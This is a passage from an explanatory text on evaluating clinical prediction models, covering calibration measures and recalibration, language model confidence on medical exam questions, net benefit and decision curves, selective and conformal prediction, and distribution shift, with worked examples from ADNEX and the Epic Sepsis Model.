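Suppose instead that a = 0 and b = 0.5. A predicted risk of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.20. Half of that is 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so the observed risk is 75%. A predicted risk of 10% has a logit of −2.20, which becomes −1.10, so the observed risk is 25%. A prediction of 50% is correct. The model's predictions are too extreme in both directions, which is typical of overfitting. A slope above 1 means predictions are not extreme enough.

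Analysts normally estimate the intercept with b fixed at 1, so that it measures only whether the risks are too low or too high overall. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81. Adding 0.81 to a logit multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to a real risk of about 20%. Its slope was 0.93, so the spread of its risks was about right. A regression model for coronary artery disease had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it in Innsbruck, so its risks were too high and too extreme.

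A model can have a good intercept and slope but still make errors that cancel out, such as predicting risks that are too low in the middle of the range and too high elsewhere. A **calibration plot** shows these errors by plotting predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the observed rate on the vertical axis, either for groups of patients with similar predictions or as a smooth curve. Perfect calibration is the diagonal line. The curve for ADNEX was above the diagonal across almost the whole range, which means the model underestimated risk there.

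Machine learning researchers often reduce the plot to a single number, the **expected calibration error** (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more patients:

ECE = Σ (nⱼ / n) × |observed rateⱼ − average predictionⱼ|

The ECE depends on how patients are grouped into bins. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 10%, another 100 have a predicted risk of 30%, and 20% of each group have the event. With a bin for each group, both predictions are off by 10 percentage points and the ECE is 0.10. With one bin for all 200 patients, the average prediction and the observed rate are both 20%, so the ECE is 0. Very small bins can instead inflate the ECE. If each bin holds one patient, the observed rate is always 0% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model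 appears miscalibrated. The ECE also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

### Overconfidence in deep networks

Deep networks have had a reputation for overconfidence since Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer mistakes. A network's depth and width affected its calibration, as did two common training techniques, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals between layers).

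One likely cause is the way developers train these networks. Training minimises a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.105 for a probability of 90% and 0.010 for 99%. Even after the network classifies every training image correctly, training can lower the penalty further by pushing the probabilities closer to 0% and 100%. The network then assigns equally extreme probabilities to new images, including some that it misclassifies. In 2018, Kumar described this as overfitting in the probabilities but not in the classifications.

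Newer networks are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The recent networks were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older, less accurate network.

The researchers then retrained four of the networks on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays of children, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. On these images, calibration error rose with the error rate, whereas the recent networks had shown the opposite pattern on ImageNet. The two convolutional networks, which process an image by combining small local patterns, were better calibrated on all four datasets than the two transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to each other. Hekler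 and colleagues think the recent networks' behaviour on ImageNet comes from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs. Medical datasets are usually much smaller, and the breast ultrasound dataset had only 780 images.

Other recent work still describes overconfidence as common in medical imaging. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, developed a training method to reduce it and tested the method on pneumonia, diabetic eye disease and skin lesions. Barfoot (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, did the same for networks that outline organs and tumours, reducing calibration error on four datasets with little loss of accuracy. Because both papers propose a remedy, they are not neutral evidence of how common overconfidence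 is. A hospital should check each network rather than assume that it is overconfident.

How researchers measure calibration also matters. Hekler and colleagues, like many others in this field, used the network's confidence in its chosen answer rather than the predicted risk of disease. A 10% risk of cancer then counts as 90% confidence in "benign". Suppose 100 women have a predicted risk of 10% and 20 of them have cancer, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 90% and all of them have cancer. The model underestimates the risk in both groups. But its confidence is 90% for all 200 women and it is right about 180 of them, or 90%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

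### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration adjusts a model's outputs to match observed rates without retraining the whole model. It requires data from patients who were not in the training set. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the simplest method, was often the most effective for deep networks.

The last layer of a network produces a raw score for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by the same number, T. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities fit the new data best. If T is above 1, the probabilities become less extreme. With two outcomes, the difference between the two raw scores is the logit of the predicted risk, so the method amounts to:

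logit(new risk) = (1/T) × logit(old risk)

Temperature scaling is the calibration equation with a = 0 and b = 1/T, so it can correct the slope but not the intercept. A T of 2 turns 90% into 75% and 10% into 25%, as in the earlier example, and leaves 50% unchanged. Because no value of T changes a prediction of 50%, temperature scaling could not have fixed ADNEX, where a prediction of 50% corresponded to a real risk of roughly 69%.

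Platt scaling estimates both a and b, so it can also correct risks that are too high or too low overall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case of Platt scaling with a constant of zero. If b is positive, neither method changes the order of the patients, so neither can improve the AUROC.

Isotonic regression sorts patients by predicted risk and fits a series of steps that never fall, without assuming a particular formula. If four equally sized groups in ascending order of predicted risk have observed rates of 5%, 12%, 9% and 30%, it merges the middle two and gives both 10.5%. It can correct a calibration curve of almost any shape, whereas Platt scaling can only shift and stretch the logits.

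Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers and can do so from a fairly small sample. Isotonic regression estimates the whole curve, so it probably needs at least the suggested minimum for drawing a calibration curve, which is 200 patients with the event and 200 without. If a step of the curve contains 50 patients whose real risk is 10%, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 18%, and isotonic regression would use that rate as the new prediction.

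Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves worked better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more reliable on the medical datasets. The small size of some medical datasets may partly explain this, although the retinal dataset had more than 109,000 images. Recalibration helped considerably with skin lesions and less with the other three medical datasets.

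Recalibration can also make calibration worse when the new images differ from those used to fit it. After temperature scaling on clean photographs, one recent network had a higher ECE on badly corrupted photographs than without recalibration. The network had been underconfident on clean images, so recalibration raised its confidence, but it was wrong more often on the corrupted images.

### The confidence of language models

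Researchers can ask a large language model to state its confidence as a percentage, then compare that with its share of correct answers. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) did this with six models and 2,000 medical exam questions in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. The average expected calibration error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5, for example, came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration.

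Two studies from autumn 2026 tested GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) used exam questions, research abstracts and difficult published cases. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions and case descriptions from rheumatology.

| Questions given to GPT-6 Sol | Correct | Average stated confidence |
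|---|---|---|
| 172 rheumatology exam questions | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 52 difficult rheumatology cases | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| 915 difficult published cases | 82.4% | 90.8% |
| 500 questions about research abstracts | 78.2% | 92.3% |
| 1,373 exam questions, some unanswerable | 82.7% | 97.3% |

The gap in the last row comes largely from 277 questions whose correct answer was "none of the above" or "I don't know", including 100 about an organ that does not exist. About three-quarters of the model's 237 errors were on these questions, and it answered 95% of the other questions correctly. It chose "I don't know" for only 9% of the questions where that was the correct answer. This matters in a clinic, where the information needed to answer a question is often missing.

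Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another, even within a specialty. The rheumatology study also tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each. On the English exam questions, the average probability Jev gave its chosen answers matched its accuracy (both 92%). On the 52 cases, the average was 66%, but only 50% of the answers were right. The gap for GPT-6 Sol on those cases was under five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with so few cases.

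Better calibration does not necessarily make reliable answers easier to pick out. Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on the 1,373 exam questions (ECE 0.063 versus 0.146). But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, both models were right about 94% of the time. Which answers are kept depends on the order of the probabilities, and GPT-6 Sol was also more accurate across all the questions.

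Warning a model that information may be missing has little effect on its stated confidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added such warnings to 500 exam questions. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, and the strongest warning lowered its confidence by one percentage point. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was right about half the time, but its average confidence stayed at 97% or higher. But the warnings did not remove any information from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

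In their other, more informative experiment, they replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38% of the questions and GPT-5 for 19%. But GPT-5 was less confident in its answers, and gave a wrong answer with high confidence for 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The wording may have made the test harder than intended, because the questions still contained enough information to determine the right answer, which was only missing from the options.

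A language model's confidence can also be estimated from the probability it calculates for each possible next piece of text, including the letter of its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared these probabilities with stated confidence on 2,487 US exam questions. The probabilities had lower average squared errors than stated confidence for every model, but the improvement was small for GPT-4o (0.09 compared with 0.10), and smaller models were still badly calibrated. Some providers do not give users access to these probabilities. For example, Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.

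These results all concern confidence in answers to written questions, and none shows that a language model can estimate how likely a real patient is to have an event.

### Calibration within groups of patients

A model that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated on some medical topics. In the study of six language models, Boie and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Calibration can also differ between groups of patients, even when the average is good.

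Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and 200 of them have the event. The model is perfectly calibrated for these patients as a whole. But 140 of the 800 patients in group A have the event (17.5%), compared with 60 of the 200 in group B (30%). If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, nobody in group B gets treatment, although the group's actual risk is above that threshold.

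This can happen when the model lacks information about something that raises the risk in group B, or when a measurement means something different in that group. For example, doctors may order a test only for the sickest patients in one group but routinely in another. Moderate calibration does not rule this out because it averages over everyone with the same predicted risk. Strong calibration would rule it out, but nobody can achieve or fully check it.

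As a practical compromise, Van Calster and colleagues recommend drawing separate calibration plots for groups chosen in advance. The groups can be based on characteristics the model does not use. For ADNEX, they drew separate plots for women before and after menopause.

The main obstacle to checking calibration within a patient group is the number of patients required. If a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients and 10% of the group have the event, finding 200 events requires 2,000 patients from the group and about 40,000 patients overall. A smaller hospital may have to settle for the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) in each group or combine its data with those of other hospitals. If the model is wrong for a group, developers can add the missing information or recalibrate the model separately for that group, which also requires enough data.

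### What the STRATOS guidance recommends

The guidance that uses ADNEX as its example comes from STRATOS, an international initiative that advises researchers on statistical methods. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), considers 32 measures for models that predict whether an event will happen. It applies to regressions, tree ensembles and deep networks alike, and treats four items as essential to report:

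- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives
- a plot of the predicted risks, shown separately for patients with and without the event

The last of these would immediately reveal a model that gives everyone the average risk, because both groups would have the same predicted risk. The ECE, O:E ratio, intercept and slope can supplement the calibration plot but not replace it. Van Calster and colleagues consider the plot especially important in external validation, because a model's average prediction is normally about right for the population used to build it.

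The researchers advise against several popular measures, including accuracy and the F1 score (a combination of PPV and sensitivity). At most of the thresholds doctors would use, a model with wrong probabilities can score better on these measures than one with correct probabilities. As an example, they recalibrated ADNEX with a method similar to Platt scaling and compared the results.

| ADNEX in 894 women | Before recalibration | After |
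|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity at a 10% threshold | 64% | 42% |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 79% | 69% |

The O:E ratio and slope are perfect after recalibration because the researchers used the same women to recalibrate the model and to test it. The results would probably be slightly worse in new patients. The AUROC did not change, although the original risks were clearly too low.

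Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points even though the probabilities had improved, because recalibration raised most of the predicted risks and put more women above the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. The sensitivity and specificity imply that the model would flag about 13 more women with malignant tumours and 105 more with benign ones. Accuracy gives both groups equal weight. But a surgeon who uses a 10% threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each additional woman with a malignant tumour who gets the right one, and recalibration would add about eight.

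## From a predicted risk to a decision

A doctor needs a threshold to act on a predicted risk. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so data alone cannot determine it.

Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose risk of some event is at least 5%. Of 20 patients at exactly 5%, on average one will have the event and 19 will not. Treating all 20 makes sense only if helping that one patient is worth at least 19 needless treatments, so the 5% threshold is a value judgement, even if nobody thought of it that way. A doctor who thinks 19 is too many should use a higher threshold, and one who would accept 50 should use a lower one.

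*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the general rule. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the event, and H the harm of treating a patient who does not. For a patient with risk p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the threshold risk, pt:

pt × B = (1 − pt) × H

H / B = pt / (1 − pt)

pt = H / (H + B)

With a threshold of 5%, H/B is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

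The rule can also turn estimates of harm into a threshold. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) did this for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They assumed that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected, so detection has a benefit of 80 percentage points. An unnecessary operation causes serious complications in 5% of women, so its harm is 5 percentage points. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

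In their data, where 41% of tumours were malignant, the threshold that produced the fewest errors was 31%. Per 1,000 women, the 6% threshold would find about 41 more cancers than the 31% threshold but lead to about 142 more unnecessary operations, or roughly 100 more errors in total. However, they estimated that about 33 women would avoid death or severe illness, while about 7 would have serious complications from an operation they did not need. Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors means treating a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation.

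Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting 1.5. The threshold also depends on the action, and is higher for surgery than for an MRI scan. Where waiting lists are long, a false positive does more harm because it delays care for somebody else. Wynants and colleagues prefer giving patients the risk itself when there is time to talk, so that they can apply their own threshold, but an emergency department usually needs a fixed one.

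### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put true and false positives on one scale. If each true positive counts as 1, each false positive costs pt/(1 − pt). Adding these up and dividing by the number of patients, n, gives:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.02 is equivalent to finding 2 cases per 100 patients with no false positives.

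A hospital does not need a model to treat everybody or nobody, so a useful model has to do better than both. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. Treating everybody makes every patient with the event a true positive and every other patient a false positive, so its net benefit is:

event rate − (1 − event rate) × pt/(1 − pt)

A decision curve plots the net benefit of the model and of these two baselines against the threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". A reader should pick a threshold and compare the lines there, because points at different thresholds use different exchange rates.

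Of 894 women, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 and wrongly flagged 164 at a threshold of 10%, giving a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all of them advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is 0.014 before rounding, which is equivalent to avoiding about 130 unnecessary operations per 1,000 women without missing any more cancers. This gain is worthwhile but smaller than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest, because almost half of the women had cancer and operating on everyone was already a fairly good policy at this threshold.

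The opposite is true of sepsis, which is much rarer. In the three Boston hospitals where Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model correctly flagged about 650 of them and wrongly flagged about 3,832 others. Epic's score is not a probability, but *Extensions to decision curve analysis* handles a yes-or-no test by treating a positive result as a risk of 100% and a negative one as 0%. The alert then flags the same patients at every threshold, and only the number of needless responses the hospital is willing to accept changes.

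At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit of the alert is:

650/31,951 − (3,832/31,951) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.0203 − 0.0063 = 0.014

| Threshold risk | Needless responses accepted per needed one | Net benefit of the alert | Responding to everyone | Responding to no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.014 | −0.018 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.007 | −0.075 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.010 | −0.209 | 0 |

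A hospital may accept 19 needless checks for each needed one if the alert only prompts a quick check by a nurse, and the alert is then better than either baseline. But if the alert prompts a course of antibiotics and the hospital accepts only four needless courses per needed one, ignoring the alert would be better.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains where these changes happen. Net benefit is positive only if the PPV, the event rate among flagged patients, is above the threshold. Here the PPV is 14.5%, so net benefit reaches zero at a threshold of 14.5%. The model beats treating everyone only if the event rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold. The alert missed 399 cases among 27,469 unflagged hospitalisations, or 1.5%. It therefore beats both treating everyone and treating no one at thresholds between about 1.5% and 14.5%.

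These figures are only illustrative, because Tuttle and colleagues counted true positives in the eight hours before sepsis but false positives over the whole stay. When they evaluated every prediction separately, the PPV was about 4%. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit would then be negative, because the PPV is below the threshold.

### How miscalibration can make a model harmful

A model can rank patients well and still do worse than no model. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have a real risk of 1% and the other 200 have a real risk of 15%, so 38 patients have the event. A model that correctly separates the two groups but doubles the risks, predicting 2% and 30%, has an AUROC of 0.81.

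At a 20% threshold, the model flags all 200 patients in the higher-risk group, 30 of whom have the event. The net benefit is 0.030 − 0.170 × 0.25, or about −0.013, so treating nobody would be better. A model with correct probabilities would flag nobody and have a net benefit of 0, although its AUROC would be the same.

Predicted risks that are too low cause the opposite problem. Suppose the model predicts 0.1% and 2% for the same patients, and the threshold is 3%. It again flags nobody, so its net benefit is 0. Treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.008, and a model with correct probabilities would have 0.025. Hoessly notes that overestimation tends to do this kind of harm at thresholds above the overall event rate, and underestimation at thresholds below it. Recalibration can often fix either problem, but poor ranking usually needs better predictors or a new model.

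A model's probabilities may not be good enough even if using them works better than treating everyone or no one. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point to a miscalibrated model that beat both baselines but could have done substantially better after recalibration. They would call that miscalibration harmful too.

The benefit of recalibration depends on which patients it moves across the threshold. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, recalibration added about eight unnecessary operations for each extra necessary one. This is close to the break-even ratio of nine to one, so the net benefit hardly changed.

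### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit gives false positives the same weight relative to true positives for every patient, although a healthy 45-year-old and a frail 85-year-old may feel very differently about surgery. The usual reply is that a decision curve covers a range of thresholds, so a model that beats both baselines (treating everyone and treating no one) across that range is useful whatever the patient prefers.

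*The continuous net benefit* notes that this reply assumes a patient's preferred threshold is unrelated to how well the model works for that patient. Each point on the curve uses data from all patients, but only some of them would choose that threshold. If older patients tend to prefer higher thresholds and the model ranks older patients less well, as the Epic model did in Boston, the curve will overstate the model's net benefit at high thresholds. Separate curves for different age groups would help if each group has enough events.

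Another objection is that the formula assumes the hospital can respond to every alert. Over the 77 days of the Boston data, the Epic model flagged an average of about 58 hospitalisations a day across the three hospitals. If staff could respond to only half of these and chose them without regard to risk, they would lose half of the true positives and half of the false positives, and the net benefit at 5% would fall from 0.014 to 0.007.

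Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, provide formulas for this situation. They calculate a "realized net benefit", the net benefit a hospital can achieve with the resources it has. In one of their examples, a model recommends patients for intensive care but only three beds are available. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then reduces the net benefit by more. A hospital can do these calculations before it switches the model on.

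*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of end-of-life care, instead bases the threshold on capacity, meaning the number of alerts the researchers wanted the system to produce. It values the outcomes separately and allows for patients who would get appropriate care without an alert. That allowance lowers the estimated benefit, as it should, because a model can only help patients whom usual care would have missed. The sepsis calculation above makes no such allowance, so it credits the alert with all 650 true positives, including any patients whom doctors were already treating.

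Accuracy and the AUROC also ignore capacity and patients' preferences, so neither objection is a reason to go back to them. A positive net benefit on stored data is a reason to try a model, but it does not show that patients will be better off.

### Withholding uncertain predictions

A hospital can set the system to withhold predictions that are too uncertain and leave those patients to a clinician. Researchers call this selective prediction. The system makes fewer predictions, but a larger share of them are correct. For example, GPT-6 Sol did better on the half of the exam questions where it was most confident than on the full set.

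Making a decision from a predicted risk requires a good measure of uncertainty, and the risk alone may not be enough. A prediction of 50% for a patient could mean that about half of similar patients have the outcome, or that the network saw very few such patients in training.

When a model predicts a 50% risk, a deep ensemble can help show whether the outcome is hard to predict or the training data were not enough to estimate the risk. Developers train several copies of a network, each from different random starting weights, and average their predictions. If five copies predict 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, their agreement suggests that the outcome is hard to predict. If they predict 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the spread suggests that the data were not enough, and the system should probably refer the patient to a clinician. Training and running five networks takes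 about five times as much computation as one. The copies can also agree and be wrong, since they all learned from the same data.

Large language models can say that they won't answer a question, but they often answer anyway. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites tests in which medical language models committed to an answer even though abstaining was an option. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises similar recent findings and adds that a model's accuracy reveals almost nothing about whether it abstains when it should. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* also distinguishes two ways of declining, saying that a model should ask for a missing blood test if the result would settle the question, and hand the decision to a clinician if the case is hard even with all the information.

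### What clinicians do when a model abstains

Most evaluations of selective prediction are simulations that assume clinicians will decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

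Each clinician handled three cases without AI, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions, and 134 to a version that withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below are for conditions where the model was wrong, plus a few where the system withheld a correct prediction.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
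|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions returned needless treatment to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed about as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Seeing predictions for the other conditions may also have drawn attention away from the one whose prediction was withheld. In respiratory failure, failing to treat may well do more harm than treating needlessly.

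The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used clinical decision support and 2 points among those who had. This suggests that experience might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness might explain part of the difference from that baseline. It cannot explain the difference between the two AI groups, which the researchers assigned at random. The study design also favored selective prediction, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. The system therefore caught every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of what it withheld was correct. A real system would rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold a larger number of correct ones. The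 study used written cases in an online survey, so clinicians might respond differently on a ward.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. The set might be "survives", "dies" or both. The method works with any model, including a deep network, and has a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer.

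The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses a finished model and a separate group of calibration patients whose outcomes are known. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, use it to predict deaths in intensive care. With 99 calibration patients and an error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration patient, take the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and subtract it from 1. If the model gave a patient who died a 30% risk of death, the score is 0.70. A high score means a bad prediction.
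2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary. The result is 90, so take the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.60.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be 0.60 or less. That means every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 40%.

A patient with a 10% predicted risk of death gets the set "survives". A patient with a 45% risk gets both outcomes, because death at 45% and survival at 55% are both probable enough to be included. With a cutoff of 0.40, an outcome would need a probability of at least 60%, so the second patient would get an empty set. A hospital therefore needs a policy for patients whose set contains both outcomes or neither. One option is to refer them to a clinician.

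The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, so that nothing distinguishes the new patient from the others in advance. If we rank all 100 scores, the new patient's score is then equally likely to be in any position. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the set contains the true outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but such a model produces larger sets.

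However, the 90% is an average over patients and over the possible groups of 99 calibration patients, not the probability that the set is right for a particular patient. With any one calibration group, the real figure could easily be 86% or 94%. You et al. cite mathematical results on why a guarantee cannot be given for every individual without further assumptions about the data.

The average can hide very large differences between groups of patients. You et al. tested the method on records from 82 US hospitals, using different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. With a gradient-boosted tree model, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, almost exactly the target. But the sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the method could reach its overall target by being right about nearly all the survivors.

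Miscalibration changed coverage for patients who died much more than it changed overall coverage. When You and colleagues multiplied the predicted odds of death by 4, the share of deaths that the sets covered rose to 59%. When they divided the odds by 4, it fell to 2%. In both cases, the AUROC didn't change and overall coverage stayed at about 89.5%. Calibrating separately for each outcome and level of predicted risk could raise coverage of deaths to 91%, but then the sets for 63.7% of patients included both outcomes, which gives a doctor no information.

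The 10% error rate counts a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad. It is not a decision threshold, so a hospital that cares more about one error than the other still has to make that judgement separately.

### When new patients differ from the calibration patients

The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same population as the calibration cases, and the pandemic severely tested that condition. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used supply-chain records rather than patient records, for tasks that included predicting payment terms and shipping conditions. Lee trained eight gradient-boosted tree models on data from before February 2020, calibrated the conformal sets on data from early in the pandemic, and tested them on data from after July 2020.

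The target was 90% coverage, but coverage in the later data ranged from 12% to nearly 100%, and it fell by more than 70 percentage points on three of the eight tasks. In a similar comparison using only pre-pandemic data, the drops were at least six times smaller. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks but could not show which tasks would fail.

The models that failed worst depended heavily on a single variable. For two of them, that variable was the sales document number, which changes with each new document. Those models began giving smaller sets of answers, which implied more confidence, but these sets usually left out the right answer. Continually adjusting the cutoff restored much of the lost coverage, but for one task the sets then contained at least 74% of the 459 possible answers. Lee's measure of dependence on one variable predicted failures much less well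 for neural networks, so this explanation may not apply to deep learning.

The same problem occurs with medical data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes models for chronic kidney disease whose coverage fell from 97% to as low as 22% on data from another source, against the same 90% target. The logistic regression looked decisive on the new data, giving a single answer for nearly every patient, but about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

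In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained a deep learning model, a convolutional network, to sort segments of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity in the brain, into six types. They then tried four versions of conformal prediction on patients whose recordings they had not used for training or calibration. All four fell well short of the target, including two that adjust the cutoff based on recordings similar to the new one. The test patients came from the same archive as the others, so even differences between individual patients may be enough to break the guarantee.

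The kidney disease study recommends tracking coverage because a fall can at least serve as a warning. But a hospital can calculate coverage only once it knows the outcomes, so if the model predicts kidney disease years ahead, the warning may come years too late.

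## Why models fail on new patients, hospitals and equipment

A hospital that buys a prediction model usually has different patients, treatments and machines from the hospital where developers built it. These differences, called distribution shifts, can make the model less accurate at ranking patients by risk or at estimating those risks. They can also break the guarantee behind a conformal set. The remedy depends on which part of the data has changed.

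### Four kinds of shift

Let X be a patient's inputs, such as age, blood pressure or the pixels of a scan, and let Y be the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. There are two ways to write it as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of shift for each of four distributions, where X is a patient's inputs to the model and Y is whether the patient has the disease. P(X) is the patient mix, and P(Y given X), which a model estimates, is the risk for patients with particular inputs. P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease, and P(X given Y) describes how patients with and without the disease appear in the data.

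| What changes | Clinical case | What it tends to harm first |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix, P(X) (covariate shift) | A model built on younger adults moves to a hospital with older patients | AUROC |
| Prevalence, P(Y) (label shift) | A disease is rarer at the new hospital but looks the same | Calibration and PPV |
| Link between inputs and outcome, P(Y given X) (concept shift) | A new treatment protocol prevents deaths among patients with the same test results | Calibration |
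| Measurement, which alters P(X given Y) | A new scanner produces different images of the same tumour | AUROC, or calibration if every reading is off by the same amount |

A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital because the patient mix is different, even if every predicted risk is still correct. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 2% risk, the other half have a 20% risk, and the model gives everyone the correct figure. Its AUROC is 0.73. At a hospital where 90% of patients are in the higher-risk group, the AUROC is only 0.55, because most pairs of patients have the same risk. Individual predictions may also get worse if the development data included few patients of the kind common at the new hospital.

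When the link between inputs and outcome changes, patients with the same data have a different risk than before. If a new treatment halves every patient's odds of dying, the model still ranks patients correctly but overestimates their risk. If the treatment helps only some of them, the ranking gets worse too. A new definition of the outcome can have a similar effect even if patients and care stay the same. For example, the 2016 definition of sepsis replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction.

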